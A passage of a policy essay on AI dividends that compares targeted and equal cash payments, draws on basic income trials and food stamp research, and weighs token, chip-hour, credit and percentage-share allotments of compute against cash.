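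The targeted payment looks far better in the table than it would in practice. A person who earned one dollar over the limit would lose $8,772. The state could avoid this by withdrawing the payment gradually, say by 50 cents per extra dollar earned, but recipients would then keep less than half of any pay rise after other taxes. People with incomes up to $17,500 over the limit would also qualify, so each recipient would get less. The American trial does not show how much withdrawing the payment would discourage work, because its recipients kept the whole $1,000 a month however much they earned.

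Targeted programs also miss some of the people they are meant to help. About a fifth of Americans who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage supplement for low earners, don't claim it. If a fifth of poor Alaskans missed out in the same way, 13,700 people would get nothing. Even if a third of the money also went to people who were not poor, the other 54,700 poor Alaskans would receive about $7,300 each, over seven times the equal payment.

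In household data from Peru and Indonesia, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken similarly found that targeted payments did considerably more good than equal ones for the same budget. This was true even though governments there estimate poverty from things officials can see, such as a family's house and possessions, and make many mistakes. Hanna and Olken's calculation leaves out complaints like those that led Iran's government to give up on targeting.

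Equal payments reduce poverty more effectively where most people are poor, because little of the money goes to people who aren't. Berman cites an estimate by Paul Segal that sharing resource income equally within each country could cut extreme poverty worldwide by between a quarter and two-thirds. In the United States, equal shares of the $350 billion that the Sanders fund might pay out would send about $37 billion to the 36 million people below the official poverty line, or about $1,000 each. Paying the $350 billion only to them would give each about $9,700.

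A dividend's defenders can answer that poverty is the wrong test. If residents own the oil together, a rich resident has as good a claim to a share as a poor one, just as a company pays its wealthy shareholders too. That argument is weaker for AI because the public's ownership is in dispute. The political argument for equal shares, that a payment to everybody has more supporters, applies to both oil and AI. But combining a payment to everybody with a tax on high incomes would still pay every voter and send more to the poor.

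### What a trial cannot copy

A three-year trial may understate or overstate how much people would change their lives if the payments were permanent. Someone who knows the money will stop may keep a job they would otherwise leave, or may use the three years to study and then go back to work. A trial can also end early, as in Ontario, where a new government cancelled a three-year basic income trial and left researchers mostly with interviews.

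Small trials also can't show what happens to prices and wages when everybody has more money. If every tenant in a city with a housing shortage received $1,000 a month, landlords could raise rents and take part of the money. In Kenya, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in prices at nearby markets, but a commenter on *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* pointed out that the estimates are too rough to rule out a meaningful rise.

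An earlier GiveDirectly trial measured this better. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 Kenyan households in several hundred villages. Each dollar raised local output by roughly $2.50, and prices hardly moved. But foreign donors funded the payments, so nobody in Kenya had to give up money to provide them.

A national payment would have no outside donor to fund it. Giving all 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly 12 times what the Sanders fund might pay out. Taxes on that scale would lower the reward for working, and people in the trials didn't pay them. The estimated reduction of 1.3 hours of work a week is therefore probably too small for a tax-funded scheme, though local spending of the payments could increase work, as it seems to have done in Alaska.

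None of the existing schemes has been large, universal and lasting. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal but small. Iran's was large and universal, but it came with higher prices, and inflation soon eroded its value. OpenResearch's payments were large, but most of the recipients' neighbours did not receive them.

The trials also took place when people who wanted work could usually find it. A recipient who worked an hour less lost an hour's pay, and the employer lost an hour's work. If AI did most jobs, as the advocates of AI dividends fear, shorter hours would reduce output much less. People would then depend on the payment for most of their income, which no trial has tested.

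## Would people be better off with compute or with cash?

Alaska, the Eastern Band of Cherokee and GiveDirectly all pay people money to spend as they choose. People given compute instead would have to sell it to buy anything else. Economists have compared cash with in-kind benefits for decades, mostly using food, and they start from the result that cash is at least as good for the recipient.

### When a benefit in goods is as good as cash

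Suppose a government gives everyone $1,000 a year of AI credit. A programmer who already spends $3,000 a year on AI uses the credit for part of that and has $1,000 more to spend on rent or a holiday, as if she had received a cheque. A retired farmer would have spent only $50 of a $1,000 cheque on AI. The credit gives him $950 of AI that he would not have bought, which is worth something to him but less than $950. *SNAP and Food Consumption*, a chapter on American food aid, traces this model to a 1945 paper by Southworth.

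Resale narrows the gap. For a person who would spend less on AI than the benefit is worth, the value is roughly:

Value = c + r × (B − c)

B is the size of the benefit, c is what the person would have spent on AI out of a cheque, and r is the part of face value that a buyer pays for unwanted credit. If the farmer can sell his spare credit at full price, it is as good as cash. If he gets 65 cents on the dollar, the $1,000 is worth about $668 to him. American food stamps sold for about 65 percent of face value on the illegal market, according to Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*

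Like the programmer, most families on food stamps spend more on food than the benefit covers. Whitmore estimated that 20 to 30 percent of recipients would spend less on food than their benefit if they received cash, and that these recipients valued their stamps at 80 percent of face value. If the others valued theirs at full face value, the average would be about 95 percent.

In *When Food Stamps Became Free*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin (2026) put the figure much lower, at 59 cents, with a range from 42 to 77. Until 1979 households had to buy their stamps, paying about 35 cents for each dollar's worth. If stamps were as good as cash and applying had no drawbacks, every eligible household would have bought them. But enrolment rose by about 25 percent when Congress made the stamps free, so many households had been going without. Finkelstein and colleagues used this response, and an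 earlier price change, to estimate what stamps were worth to recipients. They think much of the lost 41 cents was due to the trouble and stigma of applying, since most recipients would have bought that much food anyway.

If so, the paperwork hurt recipients more than the restriction to food did. A compute allotment could have both problems, because few people spend much on AI. In 2025, only about one in twenty ChatGPT users paid for it. Nearly every family buys food, but most people who received $1,000 of compute would be in the farmer's position.

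### Do people use more of what they receive?

In theory, giving the programmer credit instead of cash should not change how much AI she uses. The evidence from food stamps is mixed. Puerto Rico switched from stamps to cash in 1982, and Moffitt (1989), in *Estimating the Value of an In-Kind Transfer*, found no detectable effect on food spending, partly because many Puerto Ricans had apparently been selling their stamps already. Fraker, Martini and Ohls, in *The Effect of Food Stamp Cashout on Food Expenditures*, found that in three American demonstrations of the same switch, food spending fell by 18 to 28 cents for each dollar paid in cash instead of stamps. They excluded a fourth demonstration as an outlier.

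More recent data show a larger effect. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) tracked purchases at a retailer and found that an extra dollar of food benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, far more than an extra dollar of cash did. This held even for families whose benefit was smaller than their food budget. Hastings and Shapiro concluded that people keep separate mental budgets and treat food benefits as money for food. A study of the extra benefits paid during the pandemic, summarised in Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, also found an effect of about 50 cents.

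A compute allotment would probably lead people to use more AI than cash would, but it might not do them more good. Finkelstein and colleagues found no improvement in babies' health from food stamps and could rule out a gain in birth weight of more than 2 percent. Earlier research on the programme's introduction found benefits for babies and children later in life, so the question isn't settled. In Whitmore's data, some families who received cash bought less food, especially soda and juice, without eating worse.

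### Reasons to give goods anyway

The case for cash assumes that recipients know what would benefit them most. Many people have never tried AI for anything difficult, and an allotment might persuade them to. This argument for compute was stronger a few years ago. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), and anyone can use the basic version free. People who could benefit from AI but still don't use it probably need lessons or an internet connection more than tokens.

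Giving people goods instead of cash also makes sense when one person's use helps others, as with vaccines. A cancer laboratory's computing may help millions of patients, but an equal allotment gives the laboratory's director no more than it gives a farmer. Grants to researchers would better support such work. Some uses of AI, such as fraud and spam, hurt other people, so subsidising all use is a crude way to encourage the helpful ones.

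Deliveries of goods can also lower prices for everybody. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) describes a Mexican government trial in about 200 poor rural villages. The government randomly assigned villages to receive cash, nothing, or monthly boxes of rice, oil, canned fish and other packaged food. A box was worth about 200 pesos, or $20, and 89 percent of households qualified. The boxes lowered the price of the goods in them by about 4 percent, while cash hardly changed prices. The lower prices lasted for as long as data were collected, up to 22 months.

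In the less developed half of the villages, the goods in the boxes were 5 percent cheaper than in villages that received cash. Receiving boxes instead of cash gave shoppers there an extra gain worth about 14 percent of the transfer, but families who grew food to sell lost out. The margins of error are wide. The effect was small in the other villages because they had better links to outside markets and more competition among shops.

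Prices fell because the government trucked in food from elsewhere. Altman's plan would not add to the supply of compute, since it takes tokens from some customers and gives them to others. A public data centre would add to supply, but AI companies sell across borders, so the effect on prices would be spread across the world and tiny, as it was in the better-connected villages. In a country cut off by sanctions, the effect would be larger, as it was in the remote villages.

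In a separate 2014 study, Jesse Cunha compared what the same Mexican households ate. Families given cash ate different foods from those given food boxes, but their diets were about as nutritious, and he found no difference in the children's height, weight or sickness. The main advantage of the boxes was therefore lower prices, an advantage compute would mostly lack.

Bulk discounts are a better argument for compute. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Altman and Britain's technology secretary had discussed giving everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus for up to £2 billion. That is about £29 a person for a subscription that costs £240 a year. Anyone who valued it at £30 or more would gain more from it than from a share of the £2 billion in cash. Governments can get such discounts when the price is far above the cost of serving one more customer. They are less likely to get them for heavy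 use, because every extra token uses chip time.

In-kind benefits can also attract powerful supporters. Congress made food stamps free through the 1977 farm law, and farm states have a reason to vote for a programme that increases food sales. AI companies would have the same reason to back a compute allotment, because it would guarantee them customers. Their support might help the scheme last, but they would also lobby over what it paid them.

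### Tokens, chip-hours, credit or a percentage

A government that chose compute would need a unit to measure it in. Tokens seem the natural choice, but their price varies widely. The table gives OpenAI's list prices for the GPT-6 models in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | New text the model reads | Text it has recently read | Text it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
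| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

A token that Astra writes costs 5,000 times as much as one that Luna has recently read. OpenAI also charges 30 percent less for some requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40 percent less for those that can wait eight. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens, so the same number of tokens can do more work on a newer model. A law that promised each person a million tokens would have to specify the model, the kind of token and how quickly requests must be handled.

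Tying the allotment to a named model fixes its quality, but its value then falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the test. Altman said in 2026 that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-5.4, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. The decline may slow, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that very small models may never be good general agents and that tests make cheap models look better than they are.

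Promising tokens from the best model available avoids that loss, but the cost can rise. According to Yotta Labs (2026), Astra launched at twice the list price of the previous flagship, while Sol and Luna cost half as much as the models they replaced. If a government had promised each person 100 million tokens from the best model, its bill would have doubled when Astra launched.

Chip-hours are easier to define, because an hour on a particular chip is the same whoever runs it. Better software gets more out of that hour each year, which helps the holder, but newer chips push down the rent on older ones. Renting an Nvidia H100 for an hour cost around $8 in 2023 and less than $3 two years later. Few households could do anything with a chip-hour except sell it, because running a model takes technical skill.

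Money is the simplest unit for an AI credit. A $1,000 credit buys more AI each year as prices fall, and the government knows exactly what it has promised. Like Iran's payment, the credit loses value to inflation unless the law indexes it. It is also nearly cash, which raises the question of why holders may spend it only on AI.

The value of a percentage of capacity is:

V = s × C × P

Here s is the person's share, C is the number of tokens the industry can produce in a year and P is the average price of a token. The value grows only if capacity grows faster than the price falls. Google's business customers used 16 billion tokens a minute through its main paid channel in April 2026, according to Thompson (2026), and nearly 32 billion by October, according to Rijo. At that pace, use would quadruple in a year. If capacity grew that fast and the average price fell to a tenth of its level, a $1,000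 share would be worth $400 a year later. If customers instead kept moving to better models and the average price held steady, the share would be worth $4,000.

| Allotment worth $1,000 today | What the holder has a year later | Value then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens from a named model at $10 a million | The same tokens, at a tenth of the price | $100 |
| 100 million tokens from the best model | Tokens of better quality | $1,000, or $2,000 if the price doubles |
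| 400 chip-hours at $2.50 | The same chips, a year older | $700 if rents fall 30 percent |
| $1,000 of credit | Ten times as many tokens of today's quality | $1,000 |
| A fixed percentage of capacity | Four times as many tokens | $400 to $4,000 |

Capacity times price equals the industry's total sales if it sells everything it can produce, so a percentage of capacity is worth the same as a percentage of sales. A percentage share has recently been the best of these units to hold because AI companies' revenue has been growing very fast, but that could change. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* compares AI with gene sequencing, where the leading company, Illumina, will have about the same revenue in 2026 as in 2021 even though its customers now sequence much more, because prices fell as fast as use grew. Holders of a percentage share would have received far more sequencing each year,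 but it would have been worth no more money.

A government could pay people the same percentage of sales in cash. The levy on AI revenue would be the same size, and the farmer would not have to find a buyer.

### A trillion tokens each

On the podcast This Past Weekend, Altman mentioned giving each person a trillion tokens a year. That would take 8 × 10^21 tokens a year for the whole world, a thousand times what his plan set aside. At OpenAI's lowest list price, one cent per million tokens for text that its Luna model has recently processed, a trillion tokens cost $10,000. Providing them to everyone would cost $80 trillion a year, about two-thirds of the world's annual output.

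The billion tokens that his total does allow are also a long way off. Late in 2025 Altman guessed, with many apologies for the roughness, that one AI company might generate 10 trillion tokens a day from its best models, according to MBI Deep Dives. Dividing that among everyone alive gives:

10 trillion × 365 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 456,000 tokens a person a year

Altman also guessed that an average person produces about 20,000 tokens a day, so a year's share would equal 23 days of one person's output. The table shows the price of that share at OpenAI's rates for model-written text.

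| Yearly allotment | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456,000 tokens | $0.23 | $4.56 | $22.80 |
| 1 billion tokens | $500 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | $500,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

OpenAI's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. That is 1.2 trillion a year, or the shares of 2.6 million people. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion in 30 days. Much of this is probably text that AI agents read again and again, which costs a fiftieth as much as text they write, so the gap is smaller in money than in tokens. Even so, an equal share of today's output would give each person far less than professionals already use.

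Token use is growing quickly, though. According to Thompson, Google was processing about 107 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and Chinese companies were processing 140 trillion a day in March. Together that is about 90 quadrillion a year, including text that the models read. Altman's imagined total of 20 quintillion is about 220 times as much. If their volume quadrupled each year, Google and the Chinese companies alone would reach that total in about four years, or five if only generated text counts. By then a billion tokens of today's quality would probably cost very little, so the plan could be affordable but not worth much.

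### Delivering it

People can save cash until they need it, but a data centre can't store unused computing capacity for later. Someone would have to keep capacity ready for people with compute allotments, or buy it when they wanted to use them. If people left a quarter of their yearly tokens until the last week of December, companies would need 13 times the average week's capacity to serve them. Monthly vouchers would spread out the demand. A government could also get two-thirds more tokens for the same budget by buying OpenAI's slower service at a 40 percent discount, but an eight-hour wait would be too long for urgent questions, such as one about a sick child.

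Companies would have little spare capacity for voucher holders. Altman said at the infrastructure conference that OpenAI had always been short of capacity. In a shortage, a company would rather serve customers who pay by the token than voucher holders, for whom it has already been paid. It could meet its obligation to them with its cheapest model, at busy times or after long waits. The law would need a quality standard that inspectors could test for and would have to revise whenever a better model came out.

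A voucher for one company's models would also tie its holders to that company. OpenAI withdrew several older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought one back for paying customers after complaints. Altman said at the conference that a weather event had temporarily shut down part of the company's data centre in Abilene, Texas. A voucher that every approved provider must accept would better protect holders against failures, withdrawals and price rises, and would make providers compete for their business.

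Privacy is hard to protect with a compute allotment because people reveal who they are by what they type, even if blind signatures hide their names from the company. Altman said on the podcast This Past Weekend that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist or lawyer, but without the same legal protection, and that OpenAI could have to hand over the records in a lawsuit. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Poorer people who relied on the allotment for advice about debts, illness or immigration would leave the most sensitive records, whereas a cash payment would leave the state with only an amount and a date.

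### Free tiers and public computers

The largest in-kind compute programme in the world is the free versions of commercial chatbots. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in January 2026, according to Thompson, most of whom paid nothing. No government had to check who was eligible. But a free tier is not an entitlement, because the company decides how much each person gets and can cut it at any time. Users also can't sell what they don't use.

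In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan. Google and Perplexity made similar offers through India's two largest mobile networks. These promotions reached more people than most governments could, and the companies ran them to win customers who would later pay.

Estonia has gone further with a public scheme than most countries. Its AI Leap programme started in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the last years of school and their teachers, using a version of ChatGPT for education. The programme buys access and also trains the teachers. It fits the underuse argument better than a general allotment does, because the pupils are at the age when people learn how to use a tool.

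Public schemes that supply computing power mostly give it to researchers and companies. India's government had more than 38,000 AI chips available to startups, universities and public bodies by late 2025, at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. Divided equally among Indians, these chips would have given each person 14 minutes of chip time a year, worth about 15 rupees. The government instead offers the time to people who apply, so it can supply enough to train a model.

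The United States has run a similar pilot, the National AI Research Resource, since January 2024. Government agencies and companies donate computing time, data and models, and researchers apply for them. The pilot had supported around 600 projects by late 2025. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a permanent version at $2.6 billion over six years, about $1.30 a year per American.

California revived CalCompute in 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, a different AI safety law that included it. The law calls for a group of academics, officials and others to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The cluster is meant to support research and innovation that benefits the public, and the law does not give individuals shares in it.

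None of these programmes has given each resident an amount of compute to keep or sell. The public ones ration compute through applications because their budgets are small and the projects they are meant to support need a lot of it. They are evidence that governments can buy and allocate compute, but they provide little evidence of how ordinary households would use an allotment.

### If money could not buy enough compute

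The best argument for compute over cash is that cash might not buy much AI in a shortage. Altman said at the conference that if the industry could not build enough capacity, AI would become very expensive and go to rich people, or officials would decide who got it. Suppose each person receives $1,000 and tokens cost $10 a million, so the money buys 100 million tokens. If richer customers bid the price up to $100 a million, the money buys only 10 million, while someone given 100 million tokens directly still has all of them.

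The risk of rising prices is a good reason not to promise a fixed sum, but a cash payment can rise with the price. If the dividend were a percentage of AI sales and the companies sold the same number of tokens at ten times the price, each person would get $10,000 instead of $1,000 and could still buy 100 million tokens. An allotment of compute would be better only if the dividend lagged behind prices, as Alaska's did under its five-year formula, or if companies refused to sell to ordinary people at any price.

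Money can't always buy compute. Since October 2022 the American government has barred sales of the best AI chips to China, and Chinese companies with plenty of money have had to use weaker chips or smuggle in the banned ones. In a severe shortage, a government might also reserve computing for the army and hospitals. A legal right to compute would give everyone else a place in the queue, but the government could suspend that right, and in a real emergency it probably would.

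Trammell and Ho discuss the worry that companies would stop answering to governments once nobody needed human workers. A token allotment would not help much in that case, because the companies would still run the machines. Any state that could make them hand over 40 percent of their output could also tax them, so an allotment would not protect citizens where a tax failed. If the data centres were publicly owned, citizens would instead have to trust the officials who ran them, who could also cut off access.

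In a 1977 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman compared selling a scarce good with rationing it equally. Selling works better when people's needs differ widely, because the good goes to those who want it most. Rationing works better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal, because the people who buy at high prices are then mostly the rich. Compute fits both descriptions. Most people could use some help with a tax form, a medical letter or a dispute with a landlord, especially if the landlord has AI too. Beyond that, some people want no more compute while others want a billion tokens.

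This favours guaranteeing everyone a modest amount of good AI and paying the rest in cash. Having a model like Sol write 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, would cost $36.50 a year per person at list price. For 340 million Americans that is $12.4 billion, about 3.5 percent of the $350 billion that the Sanders fund might pay out. The text the model reads would add to the cost, but many people would use less than their limit, and the government could expect a discount. Nobody would need to sell a guarantee this small, so the programme could work without an exchange.

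It would also be worth much less than the ownership Altman has in mind, and if free tiers stay as good as they are now, many people would hardly notice it. Its value would come from giving people a legal right to the service if a company stopped offering it for free.
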